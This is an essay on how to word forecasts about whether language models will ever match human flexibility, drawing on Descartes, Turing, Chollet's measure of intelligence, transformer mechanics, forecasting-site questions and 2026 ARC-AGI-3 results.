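# Forecasting whether language models will match human flexibility

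## What is being forecast, and the background it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text, one small piece at a time, after training on a very large collection of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to draft letters, write software and work through mathematics. The range of tasks these models do tolerably well has grown so fast that researchers now argue about whether they will match people in general. Much of that argument is about flexibility, which is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones, and to adjust when the task changes. For example, someone who has never run a raffle can usually start organizing one, notice when it is going badly and try something else.

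People often confuse three claims about language models and human flexibility. The first is that no current model matches human flexibility. The second is that no model will match it by a given date, such as 2035. The third, the claim of a permanent gap, is that no model will ever match it, however anyone trains or extends the model.

Suppose a dental practice uses a language model to answer messages and book appointments. On Monday the dentist tells it that patients who cancel late must now pay a fee, unless they have small children. By Thursday the model has gone back to the old rule. A human receptionist in her first week would have remembered the change, and would probably have asked whether the exemption covers a grandmother who brings the children in. This is decent evidence that this model, in this office, is less flexible than a person. A claim about 2035 would also require knowing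 why the model lost the rule and how quickly such faults are disappearing. Perhaps the office software deleted Monday's messages, which a programmer could fix in an afternoon. The claim that language models will never match human flexibility would require a reason that applies to every model anyone could build, including models with much better memory, and this failure doesn't provide one.

If the gap between models and people is permanent, then no model will close it by 2035, and if no model will close it by 2035, then none has closed it today. These implications don't hold in reverse, so evidence that today's models fall short doesn't show that models will still fall short in 2035, or that they always will. Optimists can make the same mistake when they treat a year of fast progress as proof that models will match people by a certain date, since progress could level off before then.

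### An old argument from construction, and a reply

The idea that a machine's construction permanently limits its flexibility is almost four centuries old. In part V of *Discourse on the method* (1637), Descartes imagined machines that looked like people and copied their actions, and he offered two tests for telling them from real people. The first was speech. He could conceive of a machine that uttered words when touched in a particular place, asking what the person wanted or crying out that it hurt, but not one that arranged its words to suit whatever anyone said to it, as even the dullest people can. The second was action in general. A machine might do many things as well as people do, or better, but it would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge.

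He expected those failures because he thought reason is a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a machine's organs need a specific arrangement for each action. Life presents too many different occasions for any machine to contain enough arrangements, so he concluded that it is "morally impossible" for a machine to act in every situation as reason enables people to act.

Descartes observed that a clock made of wheels and weights keeps time better than any person can, and he took such narrow excellence, in animals as well as clocks, as a sign that reason was missing. Critics of language models make a similar argument today. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) lists "spectacular failures" among the grounds on which critics attribute the models' successes to memorisation and shallow pattern matching.

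"Morally impossible" is weaker than it sounds. Abramson (2011), in *Descartes' influence on Turing*, explains that Descartes elsewhere called a thing morally certain when it was certain enough for ordinary life, though God could still have made it false. Descartes' example was people who have never been to Rome but do not doubt that it is a town in Italy. The modern translation that Abramson quotes accordingly has "for all practical purposes impossible". On this reading, Descartes was making a very confident claim about what machines can do, but a counterexample could refute it. Abramson thinks that a single conversing machine would have forced Descartes at least to revisit his separation of mind from matter. The philosopher Keith Gunderson thought Descartes would more likely have said that God had given the machine a soul.

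The argument depends almost entirely on the premise about organs, which combines two assumptions. The first is that one arrangement of parts serves one action. The second, which Abramson draws out, is that a machine cannot acquire new dispositions after it is built, whether to improve at what it does badly or to cope with circumstances it could not handle at first. Part V offers no separate argument for either assumption, only the examples of clocks and the moving automata of the day. Descartes also held that a rational soul cannot arise from matter, but a person could reject that doctrine and still believe that machines lack the variety of parts that life requires.

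In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson treated minds as physical things, repeated Descartes's argument about organs with approval, and doubted that any computer could ever pass the speech test. He thought physicists greatly underrated the variety and flexibility of nervous mechanisms. The mathematician Alan Turing read the lecture closely and quoted from it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Abramson found Turing's copy in an archive at King's College, Cambridge. A pencil line beside the paraphrase of Descartes is so heavy that it dented the paper through five pages.

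Turing's paper contains two replies. One disputes the premise about organs. Copeland and Proudfoot describe in *Alan Turing* how the operators of the earliest large electronic computers, Colossus (1944) and ENIAC (1945), had to re-route cables and set switches by hand for each new task. Those computers fit fairly well the description of a machine that needs a new arrangement for every action. In a computer that stores its program in memory, the wiring stays the same and only the instructions change. Turing pointed out that one such machine, with enough storage and speed and a suitable program, can imitate any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states. Its variety of behaviour can come from what is stored in memory instead of from its organs. In his view, people who complained that machines could behave in only a few different ways were really complaining that machines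 could store too little.

That last remark needs qualifying. A large store can hold a program for every occasion, but somebody has to write it, and Turing estimated that about sixty people would need fifty years to write one that could pass for a person in conversation. He preferred to write a much simpler program, something like a child's mind, and teach it. Teaching matters more for flexibility than storage does, because a machine that learns can acquire dispositions that nobody built into it.

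The other reply concerns what Turing called "arguments from various disabilities", which all claim that you will never make a machine that does X. His examples of X include falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, doing something really new, and having as much diversity of behaviour as a man. People seldom gave any support for such claims, so Turing guessed at where they came from. He suggested that people see thousands of machines in a lifetime, each with a very limited purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and conclude that machines have to be like that. Most English children, he added, decide in the same way that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. *Machines will think* (Gonçalves, 2020) quotes him already saying in 1948 that the limited machinery in use until about 1940 had encouraged a belief that machinery was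 necessarily limited.

This second reply assumes that the machines people had met differed from the machines people could build in some way that matters for flexibility. Turing suggested storage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* likewise cites limited storage and speed as reasons for caution about generalising from familiar computers. Even if that assumption is true, the reply only removes a bad reason for saying "never". It gives no reason to expect success, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". It also doesn't answer anyone who can explain why a particular construction could not do a particular thing, because that person is not generalising from examples. The only way to answer them is to examine the explanation.

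Turing's test was the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He asked whether "imaginable computers" would do well at it, not whether the computers then available would. Separately, he forecast that in about fifty years, or around 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most commentators think he missed the date, though one has protested that "about fifty years" does not mean exactly fifty. In 2026, Millière and Buckner wrote that language models reliably pass short, controlled versions of the test, so the failure of machines to pass by 2000 was not proof that they never could.

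### How a current language model works

Any argument today that the way language models are built limits what they can do has to start with how they work. A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The older GPT-3 treats "940" as one token but splits "941" into two, "9" and "41". This inconsistency explains much of why such models could struggle with arithmetic on longer numbers.

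The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. The layers contain simple units that multiply their inputs by numbers called weights, add up the products and pass the result on. Large models have billions of weights. The architecture is the fixed plan for how many layers there are, what each one computes and how they connect. Nearly every current language model uses an architecture called the transformer, whose central mechanism is attention.

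Attention lets each position in a text draw on other positions. Millière and Buckner use the sentence "The student chose the class because it was easy". The token "it" enters the network with a generic vector that has nothing to do with classes. At each layer, the model scores how relevant the other available tokens are to "it". In models that generate text, only the tokens up to that point are available. The model converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, then mixes in information from the tokens in those proportions. Position i receives the sum of a(i, j) × v(j) over every position j it can draw on, where v(j) is the information at position j and a(i, j) is its share. If "class" gets a share of 0.7 and "student" gets 0.1, most of the information added to "it" comes from "class". Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, and different ones can track different relations,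 such as which verb goes with which subject.

At the top of the stack the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

P(token i | token 1, token 2, …, token i−1)

A language model's network computes the probability of each possible next token, given all the tokens so far. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. It can produce a whole essay by repeating these steps.

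The weights start as random numbers, and training makes them useful. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed the model text from books, websites, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. The model predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. It is about 0.7 if the model gave that token an even chance and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties.

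Pretraining yields a model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers to requests and on people's rankings of competing answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a task, something scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a person's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of software passes its tests or a sum has the right answer. Turing had already noticed that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives no more information than the rewards and punishments carry. Developers now largely avoid this limit by pretraining first, so that the model has a great deal of language and general knowledge before scoring begins.

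We cannot tell what a language model can do from its training objective alone. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next token. This argument overlooks later training, which has aims other than prediction, and wrongly treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. A model trained only to predict text may learn to translate, because translating helps it predict some of the text, but we have to study the trained model to find out whether it has. How a model is built still matters, and Millière and Buckner accept that mathematics can establish some limits before any training begins.

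After training, the developer normally freezes the model's weights, so a conversation doesn't change them. The model can use only the parts of the conversation that are in its current input, which has a maximum length called the context window. Longer inputs take more computation because every position may draw on many others. Millière and Buckner note that in the standard design, the computation attention needs grows with the square of the length, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much. Within the window, a model can still pick up something new. If the input contains the rules of an invented card game, for example, the model may play a passable hand with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it lasts only while the rules remain in the input.

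The network also does only a fixed number of layers' worth of computation for each token it produces, which makes problems that take many steps harder. Chain of thought works around this by having the model write intermediate text, which it reads back as part of its input before it answers. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then add them to reach 408. Writing each step lets the model run the network again and keeps the partial result available for later steps. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can train a model to produce long chains of thought, including some in which it tries an approach, finds an error and starts again.

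The model runs inside ordinary software, called the harness, which supplies its inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. A model produces only tokens, so it cannot look anything up or send an email by itself. It can write a request in an agreed format, say to search an appointment book. The harness then runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. The harness can also save the model's notes to a file on Monday and put them back in its input on Thursday. So the dentist's rule might have been lost because the harness never saved it. Or the rule might have been in the input and the model failed to apply it, which would be a more interesting failure, and one that further training might or might not fix.

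Language models differ from brains in several ways, which may or may not limit their flexibility. A brain changes its connections throughout life, while a model in ordinary use keeps the weights it had when training stopped. Millière and Buckner point out that models are trained on orders of magnitude more words than any child encounters. They also describe the computing needed to train a model like GPT-4 as available only to well-funded corporations and national governments, whereas a brain runs on about 20 watts. Children learn with a body, among objects and other people, while a language model learns mostly from records that people have left behind. Brains also send signals round in loops, whereas a transformer passes its vectors up a stack of layers and starts again for the next token.

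## Wording the forecast so that it can come out true or false

A forecast about whether language models will ever be as flexible as people needs to state in advance what counts as flexible, which people set the standard, which system is being judged, and by when. Otherwise, two people could bet on it and both claim to have won. Suppose that by 2035 a model does most office work well, but needs a month to get used to a stock system that a temp picks up in a morning. The optimist could cite the office work and the sceptic the month, even though they agree on every fact about the model.

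### What counts as flexible

Flexibility covers several abilities that don't always go together, including breadth (how many different tasks a system does well), success on unfamiliar tasks, and improvement through experience. A system trained on ten thousand tasks can have a lot of breadth and still fail at an unfamiliar one. Another system might play a new card game respectably on the first evening but be no better at it after a year.

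Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, recommends measuring the breadth of machines' abilities over the tasks that people do, which suits a forecast about matching people. People would do badly on a measure that covered every imaginable task because, as he points out, human intelligence is itself quite specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, but at finding the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow.

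"Unfamiliar" also needs a decision, because a task can be new to a system and old to its developers. If an engineer studies a puzzle from an IQ test, works out the solution and writes it down as a program, the program will solve a puzzle it has never met. The engineer did the thinking. Chollet therefore wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen. (He uses the word "flexibility" for something fairly narrow, such as being able to drive anywhere or make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. His term for handling entirely new tasks across many domains is "extreme generalization", and this is closer to what people usually have in mind when they call humans flexible.)

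Chollet's main proposal is to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill from experience, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or data. For example, OpenAI's program Five played the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Five also played only a restricted version, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

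For each task, Chollet's formula comes to roughly this:

value × average of [skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

A system's intelligence is the mean of that quantity over all the tasks in the chosen range. Skill is the score the system has to reach. Value is how much we care about reaching that score on that task, which is a matter of judgement. The average runs over the courses of practice the system might go through, and a course that never gets it to the required score counts as zero.

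The remaining terms, priors and experience, are measured relative to the length of the shortest computer program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that someone could derive from the system as it was before any practice. Experience is the relevant new information the system gets at each step of practice, added up and divided by the program's length. If a slow learner needs the same lesson ten times, the lesson counts ten times.

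Generalization difficulty is the share of the program needed for the test that someone would still have to write, given the system in its starting state and the shortest program that gets every practice example right. It is high when what worked on the practice examples isn't enough for the test. In Chollet's example, the task is to label points on a line as "true" or "false". The practice points are −0.75, which is "false", and 0.15, which is "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if the number is above zero". That rule fails on the test point −0.1, which is "true", but a longer program that stored both practice points and copied the label of the nearer one would succeed.

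Suppose two systems learn to sort a hospital's letters by department, and both sort 90 per cent of new letters correctly. System A practised on 50 letters and system B on 5,000. They would tie in a ranking by score. Suppose also that, in the formula, both systems have skill and value of 1, priors of 0.1 and generalization difficulty of 0.5. A's experience is, say, 0.9, while B's is 7.9 because it needed many repetitions to learn the same lessons.

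A: 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5

B: 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 7.9) = 0.0625

On this task A is eight times as intelligent as B, in Chollet's sense. The programmers of a third system, C, wrote the hospital's sorting rules into it before it received any letters. C also sorts 90 per cent correctly, but it had nothing left to work out, so its generalization difficulty and its result are both about 0. I made up all these numbers, and nobody could measure the real ones exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job.

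With language models, it is also unclear how to count pretraining. If practice begins when the model first reads the hospital's letters, whatever it already knows about hospitals counts as priors. If practice begins with random weights, the relevant part of those trillions of words counts as experience. This choice can change the result. Chollet thinks that measuring prior knowledge in full is generally impractical, and he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. A language model and a hospital clerk have different priors, so a forecast that used his formula literally would probably never resolve. It is much easier to pick a job that neither can do yet and count how much practice each needs.

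*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue with a title confusingly similar to that of Chollet's paper, doubts that intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. Chollet doesn't claim to have the one true definition either. A hospital with 5,000 old letters may not care that B needed all of them, but it will care when it opens a new department and has only a dozen letters to learn from. So a forecast should treat learning efficiency separately from breadth, because a model could match people at one and not the other.

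### Which people set the standard

Forecasters have used very different people as the standard. In an early version of *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a question on Metaculus, a website that collects predictions from the public, the tasks had to be easy for a typical college-educated person. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a loose name for AI with something like the generality of a human mind.) *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult. The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires a system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

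No human meets that last standard. Someone who is better than nine in ten tax lawyers is not also better than nine in ten translators, actuaries and radio producers. A model could be more flexible than any person and still fail the standard, so a "no" on this question wouldn't show that people are more flexible than models.

A standard based on the typical adult can be too low if it counts only what people already know. Most adults can't read Finnish, so a model that can't read Finnish matches them. But most adults could learn a good deal of Finnish in two years, and this ability to learn is a large part of human flexibility. A forecast should therefore state how much training, how much time and which tools the people get.

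Two careful people can give different answers about the same models if nobody has made these choices. *Turing cycles*, a blog post, discusses an article in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks, who argue that current AI already has general intelligence. The post calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so AI may have it in one sense but not in another. That seems right to me, and is a good reason to name the abilities and the people before arguing about the answer.

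### What still counts as a language model

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on which systems it covers, even when everyone agrees about the technology. In *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, Chalmers (2023) distinguishes language models, which take in and produce only text, from extended language models, or "LLM+" systems, which might also process images and sound, control a real or virtual body, query a database or run code.

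His subject was consciousness, which he distinguishes from intelligence, but his argument shows how much the choice of system matters. He examined six things that language models might lack and that consciousness might require, including senses, internal feedback loops and unified goals. Except for the objection that consciousness requires biology, he judged these objections temporary, because researchers were already building at least simple systems with the missing features. His rough credence that current language models were conscious was under 10 per cent, but he thought 25 per cent or more was reasonable for the claim that conscious extended models would exist within a decade. The estimates differ because the system and the date changed, not his theory of consciousness.

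The same thing can happen with flexibility. In the dental practice, whether a language model can apply Monday's cancellation fee on Thursday depends on what "language model" means. If it means the bare weights, and Monday's conversation is no longer in the input, the model can't apply the fee. Chain of thought might help it work out whether a grandmother with two toddlers is exempt, but can't bring back a missing rule. If the system includes a harness that saves notes, it may well be able to apply the fee.

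A multimodal model, which handles images or sound as well as text, could also read the rule from a photograph of the dentist's handwriting. A successor with a new component that updates its weights during the working day might not need notes. So the forecast "a language model will never remember on Thursday what it heard on Monday" is true if "language model" means only the weights, but it can be false if the term includes a notes file, even if nothing new has been invented.

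If a forecast doesn't define "language model", both sides can easily cheat. A sceptic can say after each success that the system is no longer really a language model. An optimist can claim victory for any machine that contains a language model, even if a separate chess program chose all the chess moves. Metaculus tries to prevent the second kind of cheating by requiring a "unified" system rather than a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam problem or report its progress while it plays a video game.

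The word "transformer" doesn't settle the matter either. Chalmers notes that only a few years before he wrote, most language models were recurrent networks, which pass information in loops. A proof about transformers would not automatically apply to those models, or to a future model that combined the two designs.

I count a system as a language model if a single trained network that reads and writes text chooses what to do at each step. It may use notes, calculators, cameras and other tools, but the developers must finalize all of these before they see the test tasks, and nobody may help during the test. Otherwise the developers could write a new tool for every task, and the test would measure their flexibility instead of the system's. This rule is partly arbitrary, and a network that works mostly from video and hardly uses text would be a borderline case. People who prefer a different rule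 can use it for their bets, as long as they write it down first.

### Deadlines and the wording of existing questions

The claim that language models will never match human flexibility can be proved false if a model does so, but it can never be confirmed, because a later model might still succeed. A forecast needs a deadline so that the sceptic can also be proved right. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) stays open until December 2199, which is probably close to the longest deadline anyone will bet on. The Forecasting Research Institute stops at 2100.

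A forecast also has to make clear what must happen by the deadline. The early Metaculus question resolves to the date when someone first publicly describes a successful system, even in a press release. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. If a laboratory built a system that did everything required, described it in a talk and kept it for its own use, the talk could resolve the Metaculus question, but the system would not meet the Institute's conditions. The same would be true if the system were on sale but cost six times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

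The early Metaculus question requires a system to pass a version of the Turing test, score at least 90 per cent on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. These tests are specific enough to check, but they are public, so developers can prepare for them. Metaculus partly deals with this by limiting practice. The training data may include fewer than ten SAT exams, and the system gets less than 100 hours to learn the game. These limits partly control for priors and experience, as Chollet's formula does, although an outsider would struggle to check how many old exams are in trillions of words of training text.

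Metaculus's later question is harder to satisfy. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which copies an older version of it, includes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send images and audio as well as text, and the judges try to expose the machine. The human standard is looser in one respect, since the tasks only have to be possible for "at least some humans". The question also includes a complex manual task, so a system that can do all desk work could still fail because it has no robot body.

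On Manifold, a site where people bet on the answers to such questions, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the worry that a rigid model, unable to create new capabilities for itself, might satisfy even this harder question. I think this objection is fair, because a system can do well on a fixed list of tasks without being able to learn anything that isn't on the list. The trader who raised it proposed to settle the Manifold question by whether they felt comfortable calling the winning system AGI. This would catch a rigid model, but people who bet on the question are partly forecasting how one person will feel.

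The Forecasting Research Institute asks about occupations instead of a fixed list, which makes its question much broader. The system must do better than professionals did in 2025 on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation. Fixing the year stops the standard from rising as professionals start to use AI themselves. But the remaining 10 per cent could include most of the unusual cases, where a flexible worker is most useful. An accounting model might still pass if it prepared every routine tax return and left the unusual ones to a person.

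The Institute also describes its standard in two ways. The main text refers to the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote refers to "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A model that was better than 95 per cent of accountants but worse than the best ones could meet the main text's standard but not the footnote's.

The Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, rather than asking directly whether one will exist. This gives the question a definite way to resolve, but panelists could be slow to admit that a system qualifies or too quick to accept an impressive one.

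Answers to questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport as probabilities. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute did this in its report on an earlier survey and corrected the wording after critics objected. The corrected version says that the average expert thinks 23 per cent of panelists will say that the state of AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" scenario. This is a forecast of a vote share, and someone sure that exactly 23 per cent would vote that way would see almost no chance of a majority doing so.

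Some questions have clear answers but little to do with flexibility. Metaculus' *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* resolved "no" based on what companies announced. *Long list of AI questions* includes a question about the year in which a model first reaches set scores on ARC, a collection of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test his idea of intelligence. Anyone can look up a score, but it covers only one kind of task. For a question about AI-generated patents, the same list relies on the best estimate of a council of judges. A question about flexibility probably needs scores for whatever people can count and judges for the rest.

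### Three questions to replace "never"

I would rewrite "language models will never be as flexible as people" as follows, using the rule above for what counts as a language model.

1. By 31 December 2035, will a language model do at least as well as the median of 200 working adults on 100 new computer-based tasks from ten kinds of work? An independent panel writes the tasks after the developers have fixed the system. The people and the model get the same instructions, time and tools. The model must also avoid finishing in the bottom quarter in any of the ten kinds of work, so that brilliance at coding can't make up for hopelessness at planning a school trip.

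2. By the same date, will a language model learn an unfamiliar computer-based job with no more practice than the median new recruit needs? The panel sets a pass mark that neither the model nor the recruits can reach on the first day, then counts the hours and worked examples each of them uses to reach it. In the third week the panel changes some of the rules, and everyone has to reach the mark again.

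3. By the same date, will a language model pass the test in question 1 using only text and its own chain of thought, with no saved notes or other tools? If the answer to question 1 is "yes" and the answer here is "no", the sceptics were right about bare models and wrong about extended ones.

The panel should include people from both sides, and the people betting should agree on its members beforehand. These trials would be expensive, so nobody may ever run them. In that case the bets should be void, because the lack of a trial doesn't show that the models would have failed it.

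Passing the tests in questions 1 and 2 would be strong evidence against a permanent gap in computer-based work. None of the three questions covers physical work, so anyone who thinks flexibility depends on having a body would need a fourth, perhaps about making coffee in a stranger's kitchen.

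## Measuring how flexible current models are

Nobody has run trials like the three proposed above, so the evidence about current models comes from narrower tests. The most discussed are the ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's visual puzzles. As of December 2026, the strongest language models get almost everything in these tests right, though in May the best models still scored below 1 per cent on the newest one.

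### What the ARC-AGI tests involve

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The same unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with yellow", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to another grid and get every square correct. Each puzzle has a different rule. In March 2025, ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder puzzles.

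ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and instead has the solver play simple turn-based games without instructions. A first-time player might press a key, see a block move, steer it onto a strange tile and notice that a door has opened. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four parts to the task: exploring, modelling how the game works, identifying the goal, and planning moves towards it. The games require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. ARC Prize calculates official scores on another 55, which it keeps semi-private to make it harder for developers to train on them.

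ARC Prize set the human standard differently for each version of its benchmark. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97 and 98 per cent, and between them they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the final set contains only puzzles that at least two people solved. For ARC-AGI-3, ten people attempted each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished all its levels on their first encounter with it. Many of the games were finished by six or more people.

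ARC Prize therefore describes the games as 100 per cent solvable by humans. This is true of the testers as a group, but a typical tester did much worse. If ten people tried every game and two finished each one, the group would have finished all the games, but the average person would have finished 20 per cent of them. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* uses official records of play to estimate that the average tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, and its estimate may not hold exactly for the semi-private games. Still, given how ARC Prize chose the games, one would expect an average well below 100 per cent.

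A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on both how many games the solver finishes and how efficiently it plays. Efficiency is measured by comparing the number of actions the solver took with a human baseline, and is called relative human action efficiency. If the baseline for a level is 20 actions and a model takes 200, it gets little credit for finishing the level. Nobody tells the models about this rule, and they can't see their scores as they play.

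Counting actions is a rough way to apply Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skill, since each action gives the solver more experience of the game. But it leaves out everything before the game, including the trillions of words in pretraining. It also leaves out thinking time, so a model that writes twenty pages of reasoning before each move gets the same score as one that moves immediately, if both take the same actions.

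### From under 1 per cent to nearly 100

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, every leading model scored under 1 per cent. ARC Prize analysed two newer models in May, and the blogger ddxgz was surprised at how low the scores still were in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. In June, ARC Prize announced a record of 1.5 per cent in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). Scores then rose very quickly.

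| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (Standard harness) | 62.7% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
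| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

The October and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results* and are probably not comparable with Astra's 62.7 per cent. Astra got that score with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that also preserved its reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. *Results* lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent, which matches the score from the second harness, but gives no harness for the later models. Much of the jump from 62.7 to 97 per cent or more may therefore come from the software around the models. The rise from under 1 to 62.7 per cent is harder to explain that way.

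Targeted training is another possible explanation. Developers can't study the semi-private games, but they can play the public ones and build thousands more in the same style. A model trained on those would be very familiar with the kind of game in the test, even though the individual games were new to it. Chollet wanted tasks that were new to the developers too, and that condition gets harder to meet the longer a test is in use.

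However, a model that has practised on similar games still has to work out each new one. ARC Prize observed Astra writing down each game's mechanics as logical rules and inventing its own shorthand to track what was happening. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It also did better when it reasoned more. At a medium reasoning setting it scored only 38.6 per cent, and the test cost $48,090, compared with $26,098 at the highest setting, because Astra took more actions and each one meant running the model again. Astra seems much more likely to have been working out the games than remembering them. This is good evidence that a current model can handle unfamiliar tasks of this sort about as efficiently as people do, if efficiency is measured by the number of actions.

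Other current models do well on grid puzzles but badly on the games. In ARC Prize's November results, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5, 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. Some of that drop may come from the harness. Even so, anyone who judged these models by the grid puzzles would have badly overestimated them at the games, and a forecaster should expect similar surprises when using the games to predict performance on other tasks.

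At the launch of Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on it as the model that marked AGI's arrival. ARC Prize's organisers disagreed that a near-perfect score on their games would prove this. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports their point that the games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A dental practice is neither closed nor deterministic, so a patient who was happy with a 9 a.m. appointment last month may be furious about one today for reasons nobody has recorded.

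### Switching between rules

Flexibility also includes giving up a rule that has stopped working. Neuropsychologists have tested this in people for decades, often to look for frontal lobe damage. *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models* (Kennedy and Nowak, 2024) used two of the neuropsychologists' tests on four models of the time.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the solver matches a card to one of four others by shape, colour or number, and is told only whether the choice was right. After six right answers in a row, the rule changes without warning. Kennedy and Nowak described the cards in words, such as "triangle red 4". Their other test used pairs such as "m5". The solver had to report either whether the letter was a vowel or whether the number was odd, and again had to work out which from the feedback. Each model took each test eight times, with 25 turns each time.

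There was no human comparison group. Instead, Kennedy and Nowak calculated how well a solver would do if it switched rules properly but was always unlucky in its guesses:

worst case = n ÷ (n + t − 1)

Here n is the number of right answers before the rule changes, and t is the number of possible rules. If n is six and t is three, an unlucky solver makes two mistakes before it finds the right rule and then gets six answers right, so it scores 6 ÷ 8, or 75 per cent. If t is two, it makes one mistake and scores 6 ÷ 7, or about 86 per cent.

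GPT-4 scored 82 per cent on the cards and 87 per cent on the letters and numbers, just above the worst case on both. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 28.5 and 22.5 per cent, although it was almost perfect when the rule stayed the same. A solver that found the first rule and never switched would get six of 25 answers right, or 24 per cent, so Gemini's scores are about what one would expect if it did the same. GPT-3.5 also did very badly on the cards, but it could hardly match them by shape or colour even when the rule never changed, so its low score is weak evidence about its ability to switch rules.

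These results are now mostly of historical interest. The instructions also made the card test unusually hard for a language model, because they told it to reply with only a card number. It couldn't write out a chain of thought such as "colour has stopped working, so try shape". The test was easy in another way, because the instructions listed all three rules in advance, whereas a new receptionist rarely gets a list of every way the office might change.

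The comparison between models is still useful. All four were transformers, and one could switch rules under conditions where another could not, so the transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the failure. Kennedy and Nowak couldn't find out what made the difference, partly because the companies had published so little about the models.

### A profile of many abilities

A forecast about breadth needs evidence from more than games and card sorting. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, tries to provide it by scoring ten broad abilities taken from psychologists' research on human intelligence. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and the full 100 represents the level of a well-educated adult.

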